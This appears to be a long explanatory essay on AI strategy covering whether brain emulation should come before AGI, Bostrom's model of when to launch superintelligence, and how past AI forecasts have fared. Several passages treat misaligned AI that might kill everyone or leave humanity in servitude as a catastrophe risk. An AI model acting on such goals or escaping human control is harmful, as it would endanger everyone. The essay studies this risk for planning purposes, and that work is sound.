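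### Should emulation come before AGI?

The case for developing emulation before AGI is that people have long experience of human minds, and an accurate copy of a decent person should share that person's values. Developers who build AGI from scratch have to specify those values or train them in, and might fail. The table shows three possible advantages of emulations and the doubts Bostrom raised in *Superintelligence* (2014), as summarised in *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the book.

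| Possible advantage | Doubts |
|---|---|
| People understand better how emulations would perform | They understand much less about modified emulations, and developers could design an AI to be understandable |
| Emulations would inherit human values | This might take a more exact copy than useful work does, and humans are often not very nice |
| The takeoff might be slower, which would make it easier to control | It isn't clear why it would be slower, and a slow takeoff makes it more likely that several rival powers emerge |

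Another objection to developing emulation first is that people would still have to deal with AGI. An emulation is limited by the brain it copies, so AGI built from scratch would probably become more powerful eventually. People would then face two dangerous transitions instead of one.

Whether that is worse depends on how much the emulations help. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if biological humans build it, and that the arrival of emulations has a 5% chance of causing one. If emulations then halve the danger from AGI to 10%, the total risk is:

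1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5%

This is better than 20%. If emulations reduce the danger from AGI only to 18%, the total is 22%, which is worse. With these numbers, emulation should come first if it would reduce the danger from AGI by at least a fifth.

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that emulations would help a lot with making AGI safe. People could copy unusually intelligent and ethical individuals, and these emulations might think about 1,000 times as fast as biological humans (a figure from Hanson), so they could do a thousand years of thinking about AGI safety in one year. AGI would also have less of an advantage over fast emulations than over ordinary people. *Digital people could make AI safer* adds that emulations would be much cheaper to consult than biological humans, so developers could use human judgement at many more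 points in an AI's training.

Eth acknowledged a problem with this argument. In the economy Hanson describes, companies make copies of the most profitable emulated people, who may not be the most ethical. Fierce competition could also lead companies to neglect safety when they build AGI.

### The danger of half a brain

Working on brain emulation may be a bad idea even if it would be good for emulation to arrive first. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom wrote that efforts to emulate the brain "would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they succeeded. Neuromorphic AI borrows some of the brain's design without copying any particular person's brain.

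Bostrom and Eth both consider AI that only partly resembles the brain the most dangerous of the three kinds. It would be messier than AGI built from scratch, and so harder to align with human values, but it would lack the compassion that a complete copy of a brain might have. Eth plotted safety against similarity to the brain as a J-shaped curve, in which safety falls as an AI becomes somewhat brain-like, then rises steeply as the AI approaches a full copy.

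Some opponents of emulation research argue that it does harm until it completely succeeds. Researchers have to learn how parts of the brain work before they can emulate all of it, and AI companies could use each discovery long before anyone finished the emulation. A project might also train neural networks to fill in whatever its researchers couldn't measure. The result might behave like its human original for half a minute and then gradually diverge from it.

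This argument is weaker for some kinds of research than for others. For example, a map of the brain's wiring probably reveals less about how the brain learns than a study of how its connections change. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* considers delaying the research that emulation needs, but notes that brain imaging and neuroscience also benefit medicine.

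Deciding whether to fund emulation therefore requires knowing how the funding would change the chance of each order, as well as which order is best. Continuing the example, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if neuromorphic AI comes first, 20% if AGI built from scratch does, and 14.5% if emulation does. Emulation research lowers the risk by 5.5 percentage points if it causes emulation to arrive first instead of AGI built from scratch, but raises it by 10 points if it leads to neuromorphic AI instead. To break even, the research would have to add nearly twice as much to the chance of emulation coming first as to the chance of neuromorphic AI coming first.

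Bostrom concluded that emulation would probably make the first transition safer, but that its overall effect was unclear when the second transition was included. He thought promoting emulation made more sense for someone who was pessimistic about humans controlling AGI unaided, wasn't very worried about neuromorphic AI, and expected emulation and AGI to arrive at about the same time.

### Too late and too expensive?

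Emulation and AGI no longer look likely to arrive together. A 2026 analysis, based mainly on the brain emulation report by Zanichelli and colleagues, estimates that emulation would still be about a year away if AGI arrived tomorrow. Neurons take months to grow in a laboratory, and even a highly intelligent AGI would need to slice and scan a real brain. The analysis allows 3 to 12 months to learn how neurons respond and change, 2 to 4 months to test the method on a mouse, and 2 to 4 months to scan a human. The total is 7 to 20 months, if nothing goes badly wrong.

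The estimates of cost and speed are just as damaging to the case for emulation. One emulation would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mostly to hold its trillions of connections in memory. At $2 per chip per hour, it would cost $40,000 an hour to run. It would think at most five times as fast as a person, so the work a person does in an hour would cost at least $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior human expert. If chip prices halved every two years, the emulation would take at least a decade to become as cheap as the expert, and AI would be getting cheaper too.

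These figures undermine two of the main arguments for putting emulation first. Emulations would not be cheap to consult, and in a year they would do five years of thinking, not a thousand. They might not be trustworthy either. Drugs that slightly change the brain's chemistry can change a person's mood and memory, so an emulation with small errors might behave like someone permanently drunk.

Emulations could still help if governments paused AI development for long enough to build them. The analysis gives a 1% chance that such a pause happens and emulations turn out to be useful. It estimates that spending $100 million now would bring emulation forward by about nine days, which might raise the chance of its arriving before the pause collapsed by 0.3%. If having emulations in time would cut existential risk by ten percentage points, the benefit is:

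1% × 0.3% × 10% = 0.0003%

The estimated probability is three in a million. Every input is a guess, but emulation would become an important part of AI safety only if several of them were much too low.

The argument about timing depends on AGI arriving within about 20 years. If AGI took until the end of the century, emulation might well come first, and the older debate would matter again. But some people in the field have become more doubtful that emulation would reduce the risks from AI. One is Max Schons, a co-author of Zanichelli's, who began working on emulation mainly for that purpose. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons is less certain because AI is developing so fast, and puts more weight on emulation's other uses.

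### APM before or after AGI

If APM came before AGI, it could supply far more powerful computers. Developers would then need less understanding to build AGI, because they could rely more on brute-force computation. Eth points out that nanotechnology could also produce tiny probes for studying living brains, which might favour emulation.

The main argument for AGI first is that a safe AGI could help people control the dangers of APM, whereas APM would do little to make AGI safe. Suppose that AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in either order, and that APM has a 5% chance without AGI's help and a 1% chance with it. The total risk is 24% if APM comes first and 21% if AGI does. But rushing AGI to get it ahead of APM would leave less time to make AGI safe, and there is little reason to try, since most forecasts already put AGI first.

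### Crucial considerations

The debate about emulation includes several points that could overturn a whole plan, which Bostrom calls crucial considerations. The table gives figures for a hypothetical research programme that makes emulation four percentage points more likely to come first, using the same risks as before.

| What the funder has noticed | Effect on the chance of catastrophe | Fund it? |
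|---|---|---|
| Emulations have human values and could help with AGI | Down 0.22 points | Yes |
| The research also makes neuromorphic AI four points more likely to come first | Up 0.18 points | No |
| Sticking to wiring maps would cut that to one point | Down 0.12 points | Yes |
| AGI will probably arrive long before emulation or neuromorphic AI | About zero | It hardly matters |

The answer changes from yes to no and back to yes. The last row differs because it makes both the benefits and the harms very small. The 2026 analysis estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by only about a day.

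Bostrom thought faster progress in computer chips was probably bad, because it would bring dangerous AI sooner and he considered the risks of waiting low. *Superintelligence 27* gives a counterargument from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of aliens spreading through space, so something may almost always prevent this. It probably isn't hostile AI, since an AI that destroyed its makers could spread just as visibly. If civilisations usually fail at a late stage, humans should worry more about other dangers, and waiting is riskier than Bostrom thought. But the main obstacle may be one that humanity has already passed, such as the origin of life.

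It is hard to know how far to trust an argument like this, because there may always be another consideration that nobody has noticed. Suppose there is one more, with a 30% chance of reversing the conclusion. The conclusion is then 70% likely to be right. If there are two, it is right when neither reverses it or when both do:

0.7² + 0.3² = 58%

With three, the figure is 53%, barely better than tossing a coin. If being wrong does as much harm as being right does good, a 58% chance of being right gives only 16% (58% − 42%) of the expected benefit of certainly being right.

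This is a reason to act on arguments with few steps before arguments with many. The case against making uranium easier to enrich has very few steps, and it is hard to think of a consideration that would reverse it, whereas the case for funding emulation depends on the order of several inventions, the character of minds that don't exist and how companies would behave in an unprecedented economy.

### Can anyone estimate long-run effects?

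Some critics reject this kind of planning altogether. Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, writing about nanotechnology, called predictability "irrelevant" to preparing for the future. They thought society should instead learn from experience, pay close attention to the present and build institutions that can adapt quickly.

Bostrom replied that all of these rely on prediction. Learning from experience is useful only if past lessons will still apply, and choosing an institution that will adapt well requires predicting how it will behave. He also argued that the distant future can be easier to predict than the near future. For example, someone may know where a traveller will be five hours into a journey without knowing where the traveller will be after one.

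Bostrom is right that people can't plan without making some predictions, but this doesn't show that anyone can predict well enough to choose between emulation and AGI. His example of a traveller doesn't show it either, because the traveller's destination is known and the order of inventions is more like the route.

The problem is worse when there are good reasons on both sides. Taking a different road to work might also change history, but people can ignore this because they have no more reason to expect a good change than a bad one. With emulation research, there are specific reasons to expect both great good and great harm, and these may not cancel out. Someone who can't tell which reasons are stronger may have no sensible estimate of the net effect, and putting a number on each step won't produce one.

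A recent proposal is to leave many of these questions, such as how to divide up distant galaxies, until AI can help answer them. Its supporters expect AI to make strategic research 100 times more productive, perhaps in about five years, though they give a range of 1.5 to 15 years. Until then, they want researchers to focus on decisions that can't wait, such as how to stop early AI systems from concentrating power in a few hands.

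One reply is that the help may not come in time. AI might become good at engineering long before it is good at philosophy, or a company might keep its best models to itself. If there is a 50% chance that AI will later do vastly more work on a question, research on it today loses only about half its value. Some questions are more than twice as important as others, so that loss often won't be enough to change what a researcher should work on. At 90%, the research loses about nine-tenths of its value, which usually is enough. Supporters of the proposal think the chance is well above 90% for some questions, while the reply's author thinks this is true of few.

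The case for waiting is fairly strong for emulation. People don't yet need to decide what role emulations should play in a world that already has AGI. Funders do have to decide whether to pay for brain mapping now, but they can judge it mainly by its value to medicine and neuroscience, which is much easier to estimate than its effect on which technology arrives first.

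## Calculating when superintelligence should arrive

Forecasters estimate when a technology will arrive, but anyone who can influence the date also needs to know which date would be best. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tried to calculate the best date for people alive now. He took what philosophers call a person-affecting view, in which people who might be born later don't count. He also left out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds.

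About 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence that worked as intended might cure their diseases and reverse ageing, so more people die with every year of delay, but launching one too early might kill everyone. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a risky operation now or wait for a better surgeon, who may not become available before the patient dies.

| Input | Values Bostrom uses |
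|---|---|
| Remaining life expectancy without superintelligence | 40 years |
| Life expectancy after a successful launch | 1,400 years |
| Chance that launching today would kill everyone | 1% to 99% |
| Yearly fall in that chance through safety work | 0% to 99% of its current level |
| Quality of life after a successful launch | The same as now, twice as good or ten times as good |
| Yearly discount on future life | 0% to 5%, usually 3% |
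| Aversion to risk | None, or estimates from health economics |

The 40 years is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (just over 30). The 1,400 years is how long people would live on average if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year.

### Now or never

In the simplest version, people either launch superintelligence today or never build it. If the chance of catastrophe is x and a success gives people L more years on average, launching gives an expected (1 − x) × L years. This equals the 40 years they already have when:

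x = 1 − 40/L

With L at 1,400, the break-even risk is 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, making L 60, the break-even risk would still be 33%. These numbers are so high because, under the formula, a 10% chance of living 1,400 years is better than living 40 years for certain. Few people would take that bet, and Bostrom's later versions of the formula allow for their reluctance.

### When to stop waiting

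People could also delay the launch while researchers make it safer. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Waiting one year lowers it to 45%, a gain of five percentage points. But about 1 person in 40 dies during that year, and half of them would have survived a launch, so the delay loses 1.25 points and is clearly worthwhile. Once the risk is down to 10%, another year gains only one point and loses 2.25, so launching is better than waiting.

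The exact rule is to wait as long as:

r × p + 1/L > (1 − p) / 40

Here p is the current risk and r is the rate at which it falls. The left side is the year's gain in safety, plus the small value of one more year of ordinary life. The right side is the chance of dying that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded. Rearranging gives the risk at which to launch:

p = (1/40 − 1/L) / (1/40 + r)

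A 10% yearly fall is equivalent to a continuous rate r of 0.105, which gives a launch level of 18.6%. Falling from 50% to that level takes 9.4 years. The table combines these launch levels with some of Bostrom's waiting times.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk is | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31 years |
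| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years instead of 31 in the top right corner, a misprint that a reader found by recalculating it.)

The waits are mostly short, but for different reasons. In the bottom row, researchers soon make the system safe. In the top row, they make so little progress that most people would die before the risk fell much, so the best choice in the model is to launch at once, even with a 50% chance of killing everyone.

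### Discounting, quality and caution

Some people care less about benefits in the distant future. With a 3% yearly discount, a 1,400-year life is worth only 1.8 times as much as a 40-year one, instead of 35 times. This lowers the break-even risk in the now-or-never version from 97% to 44%.

A better life after launch has the opposite effect. Risk aversion again favours waiting, and Bostrom represents it with a formula in which doubling the amount of life makes it only 1.67 times as valuable. The next table adds these inputs one at a time, starting from a 50% risk.

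| Version of the model | Wait if risk falls 1% a year | Wait if risk falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | None | 9.4 years |
| With a 3% discount | 29 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is also twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| With aversion to risk as well | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

When safety work is slow, the best choice changes from launching now to waiting 29 years and back again across versions of the calculation, although none of the changes between versions concerns how dangerous the AI is. The best launch date varies less when the risk falls by 10% a year, but in the last version people would still launch with a 21% chance of catastrophe.

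### Fast, then slow

Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help them. The easy gains would soon run out. This is one of Bostrom's eight scenarios, with the risk worked out from a starting level of 50%:

| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI exists | 5 years | 10% | 30% |
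| First months with the finished system | 3.6 months | 70% | 21% |
| Next year | 1 year | 25% | 15% |
| Next five years | 5 years | 10% | 9% |
| Afterwards | No limit | 2% | Falls slowly |

The best plan here is to pause for 1.3 years after AGI becomes available, which captures both periods of fast progress, and then launch with a 15% risk. If the risk had started at 20%, the best pause would be 3.6 months.

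A decision-maker who could also speed up AGI would do so. The best launch date would then be about four years from now instead of 6.3, with a risk of about 20% instead of 15%. The higher risk is worth taking in this model because about 5% of people would die during the extra two years of waiting. Bostrom summarizes the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should reach AGI quickly and then be ready to slow down before deploying it fully.

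This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed burst of safety progress after AGI. Nobody has measured these rates of progress, and a hurried project might leave researchers less prepared to use the finished system well. If safety work went no faster after AGI than before it, pausing then would have no special advantage.

Bostrom also modelled safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The tests help only if decision-makers act on the results, launching sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, instead of choosing a date in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthened the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cut the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortened the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raised the risk.

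### Can people end a pause when they choose?

The model assumes that somebody can choose the launch date. Bostrom admits that nobody has this control and lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, development might move to military projects or less careful countries, or chips might keep improving so that progress is explosive when the pause ends. A temporary pause might also become permanent.

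He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead over competitors, because it ends automatically when they catch up. But he puts current leads at a few months, much shorter than the 1.3 years in the example. A longer pause would need competitors or governments to agree, and he thinks tightly enforced agreements are the most likely to become permanent.

If we count only years of life in the example, launching as soon as AGI exists gives people about 990 expected years, and launching after the pause gives about 1,150. The advantage of pausing disappears if there is a 15% chance that the pause never ends.

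When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, one reader replied that most of the items on his list describe failed pauses. The reader said a successful pause would also cover chips and algorithms, and would end when the world agreed that it should. This is a fair description of a successful pause, but someone deciding whether to campaign for a pause has to consider the chance that the resulting pause would fail.

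The recommended wait shrinks as the risk falls, and it reaches zero at the launch level. Another reader misunderstood this and thought that following the model would postpone the launch forever, because a recommendation to wait three years today would be followed next year by a recommendation to wait three more. Bostrom describes a more realistic version of endless postponement, in which the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting and are replaced by others like them.

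### Who would live for 1,400 years?

Several readers called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary, but answered that his fuller models don't depend on it much. He is right, because at a 3% annual discount rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth 32.6 undiscounted years, and an endless life is worth 33.3.

A more serious objection is that the figure is an average that holds only if everyone gets the treatment. One critic considered a case in which only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires get it. The average person would then gain about four and a half hours of life, and the break-even risk in the simplest version would fall from 97% to about 1 in 80,000.

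The model also treats a failed launch as death and nothing worse, though some readers feared permanent servitude under whoever controlled the AI. If the harm of failure equalled the benefit of 1,400 good years, the break-even risk would be 49%. The model could also overstate the harm of failure, since Bostrom notes that an AI with the wrong goals might not kill everyone.

Better medicine could delay the best date for superintelligence, even if superintelligence would work as hoped. In a scenario where AGI already exists and carries a 50% risk, the best pause is 1.3 years. If ordinary medicine had already cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or 15 years with a 1.5% discount rate. A critic complained that Bostrom says such a breakthrough could delay the best date considerably but never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom replied that progress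 against ageing has been slow so far, but that AI might speed it up before superintelligence exists, which he sees as another reason to pause late.

### Whose consent?

A heart patient can refuse surgery, but nobody could opt out of a launch, even though the best launch date differs from person to person. The formula gives each person's best date, assuming a constant yearly chance of dying. If the risk from a launch is 50% now and falls by a tenth of its value each year, someone expected to live another 10 years should want to wait about four months. Someone expected to live another 60 years should want to wait almost 13 years, until the risk is 13%.

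Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch, so he argues that a policy which gives extra weight to the worst off should choose an earlier date. But some people don't want a much longer life at all. Bostrom suspects that this is mostly because old age is now so unpleasant, and cites a study of hospital patients over 80. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

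The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the model leaves out much of what people value, such as their children's happiness or the survival of the world. He compared it to letting a social planner decide when a patient has surgery. Bostrom answered that analysing the trade-offs can inform a choice without settling who should make it. That is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but it leaves the question of consent open, because a launch can be best on average even if most young people would reject it.

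### If future people count

Haggstrom, a mathematical statistician, thought it very unlike Bostrom to focus on people alive today. Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the distant future matters enormously, and in 2003 he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called it "sociopathic" to care about living people but not about whether humanity continues. He said this view implies that earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view may be part of the truth and is worth studying separately, though he doesn't endorse it as the whole truth. He also argued that governments' decisions come closer to favouring living citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally.

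Both points are reasonable, but Habryka is right that some of the paper's statements go further than its assumptions allow. For example, the abstract opens by saying that developing superintelligence resembles risky surgery more than Russian roulette, but a patient's death in surgery doesn't prevent everyone else's descendants from being born, as human extinction would.

Bostrom left the calculation for future people to later work, which he says may never get done. A simple version is easy to derive. If the number of future people is vast, what matters most is the chance that humanity survives, and deaths during the wait hardly affect it. The main cost of waiting is then b, the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity first. If a successful launch would end those other dangers, the best time to launch is when:

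p = b / (b + r)

McAleese (2022) similarly concluded in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined. The table shows the results when the risk from AI falls by 10% a year.

| Who counts | Launch when risk is | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
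| People alive now, who give up a tenth of their expected years for future people | 6% | 11 years | 20 years |
| All future people, with other dangers at 1% a year | 9% | 8 years | 17 years |
| All future people, with other dangers at 0.1% a year | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |

The second row extends a calculation by one of Bostrom's readers. With a starting risk of 20%, people who made this sacrifice would expect to live about 1,000 more years instead of 1,120, but the chance of extinction at launch would fall by two-thirds.

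## How past forecasts have fared, and why they fail

Bostrom's launch dates are only as reliable as the estimates of risk and timing behind them. One way to judge such estimates is to check how earlier forecasts turned out.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

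In July 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three years earlier, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts on AI 8.6%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The superforecasters' score is:

(0.023 − 1)² = 0.95

The experts' is 0.84, which is also very bad.

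Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 20% likely can expect a score of 0.16 by saying so, 0.20 by saying 0%, and 0.25 by saying 50%. But one score proves little, because events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times. A fair assessment needs many questions with known outcomes, and only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had outcomes when the institute graded them. Nobody can yet score a forecast that something will happen by 2050 unless it has already happened.

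For its long-range questions, the tournament used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This discourages careless answers, but a group whose members all make the same mistake will score well.

Consistency is easier to check, because it doesn't require waiting for the outcome. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and a 3.8% chance that it would do so before 2070. The second probability can't be higher, because any year before 2070 is also before 2100. The difference is small, but it suggests that these numbers are rough impressions.

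### The older record

In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997.

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala found little difference between experts' predictions and other people's, or between recent predictions and those that had already failed.

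The forecasts we can grade are a biased sample of forecasters' mistakes. Every prediction in the collection whose date had passed was necessarily too early, because AGI hadn't arrived. The bias runs the other way for distant dates. In 2026 we can grade a forecast of 2054 only if the event has already happened, which makes the forecast too late.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy searched for past forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and could be graded, but found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge, and few came with probabilities. He usually had no simple forecasting method to compare them with, so he couldn't tell whether a correct forecast had been difficult or obvious.

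In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright asked a panel to grade the list in 2002. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and timely, but about 80% of those on computing and communications. Kahn and Wiener did best in fields where costs were falling along a steady exponential trend.

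### Forecasts since 2022

As well as the Olympiad result, AI did better than expected on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters had given these four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Rapid improvement in language models probably explains most of these errors, so they are closer to one mistake than to four separate ones.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. For 2024, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 600,000, but the actual figure was about 10,000. The forecasters underestimated progress in software and overestimated progress in equipment that companies had to build and pay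 for, so general scepticism about new technology doesn't explain their errors. Drexler made a similar mistake about equipment in his early dates for molecular manufacturing.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat either of two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which "no change" is a good guess, though it is a bad one for AI.

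People who followed AI closely did better on benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly early in their careers and expecting HLMI by 2040, forecast that year's progress. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 81% |
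| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The revenue forecast was far too low, partly because the survey supplied an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives only $19 billion.

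In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Todd, a LEAP panelist, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists expected. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

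Todd's comparison mostly covers benchmarks and revenue, which have risen very quickly. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment yet.

LEAP's forecast of time horizons became outdated before the survey closed. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May. That passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

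### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made unusually specific predictions that can be compared with actual progress. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, calculated that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that speed, events that the scenario places a year apart would be about 18 months apart.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at $20 billion instead of $18 billion. The best SWE-bench score was far behind, rising from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of to 85%.

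The grade depends on how the predictions are combined and which version of the forecast is used for comparison. The 65% comes from averaging categories of predictions. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. Time horizons were growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the original model, but at only 66% of the pace in the published graph, which contained an error.

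A preliminary update in July put the overall pace at 75%, and by August the authors' range was 70% to 90%. Some of that rise may be because they had stopped counting the old mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench. They also found mistakes in the scenario. For example, it had China merging its AI projects into one by mid-2026, which had not happened.

Then, in November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's study of Anthropic that AI's speed-up of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. Progress can therefore lag a forecast on most measures but run ahead of it on the one the forecasters care about most. Lifland and colleagues are also grading their own forecast, although they published their predictions and calculations for others to check. Even by the lowest of these grades, *AI 2027* was closer to events than most forecasts that seemed more cautious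 when it came out.

### Mathematics in 2026

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Only one, the Poincaré conjecture, had been solved before 2026. Several groups had forecast when AI would solve one:

- In December 2024, AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a median of about 2054 for solving an open problem of this rank, Todd reports.
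- In August and September 2025, LEAP's experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving one or substantially helping by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025)).
- Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.
- As of June 2026, the 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) gave a median of December 2035, for an AI working independently.
- In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that it would happen that year, according to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

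On 8 September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents had worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

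Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in papers. Mathematicians, AI or both resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. The normal rate was about 1% a year. Nearly a third of the top 300 were resolved in the same six months, which would ordinarily have taken more than 25 years.

Forecasters had evidence that this might happen. At the beginning of 2025, Demis Hassabis said that DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, and press reports later suggested that the problem was Navier–Stokes. His date was off by about two months, though a competitor was first. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland called Hassabis's statement the biggest influence on his forecast of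 a 40% chance by 2030. The median forecast for both experts and superforecasters was about 20%. Mayland suggested that some panelists had never seen the statement, or that the rules of the question had lowered their forecasts.

Those rules could produce strange scores. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute says so, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A solution from September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028, so the answer for 2027 will almost certainly be "no". Mayland noticed the two-year rule and gave 2%, which will earn a nearly perfect score of 0.0004. Someone who foresaw AI's progress but said 90% because they missed the rule would score 0.81. Official recognition could also take much longer than two years, as it did for the Poincaré proof, where the institute's announcement came seven years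 after publication.

### Forecasts that came too early

The best-known forecasts that overestimated AI are about jobs. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States instead grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists Hinton's forecast as one of four failures. The other three are predictions for 2025 by company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human.

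Only one of the ledger's five settled forecasts came true, but this success rate is not representative because the ledger was compiled from the "loudest" predictions. The one success also shows why a forecast's probability matters. The ledger lists Eliezer Yudkowsky as having predicted an Olympiad gold by 2025, but he had said only that the chance was at least 16%. At 16%, his Brier score is 0.71, much worse than the 0.25 he would have scored at 50%.

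Todd thinks that company leaders have been only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expect in six months tends to happen in six to 18 months. This seems about right for coding, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. It doesn't fit Hinton's forecast, which still hasn't come true after ten years. AI became good at reading scans, but radiologists also do work that AI can't yet take over, and cheaper scans can increase demand for that work. Most forecasters have expected AI to replace workers sooner than it has, even though it has become able to do well-defined tasks sooner than most forecasts predicted.

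### Why forecasts fail

In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Todd often forecast a number halfway between the new trend and the old one, and the new trend continued. When either trend might continue, the midpoint can be an unlikely outcome, so giving a probability for each trend would be more informative.

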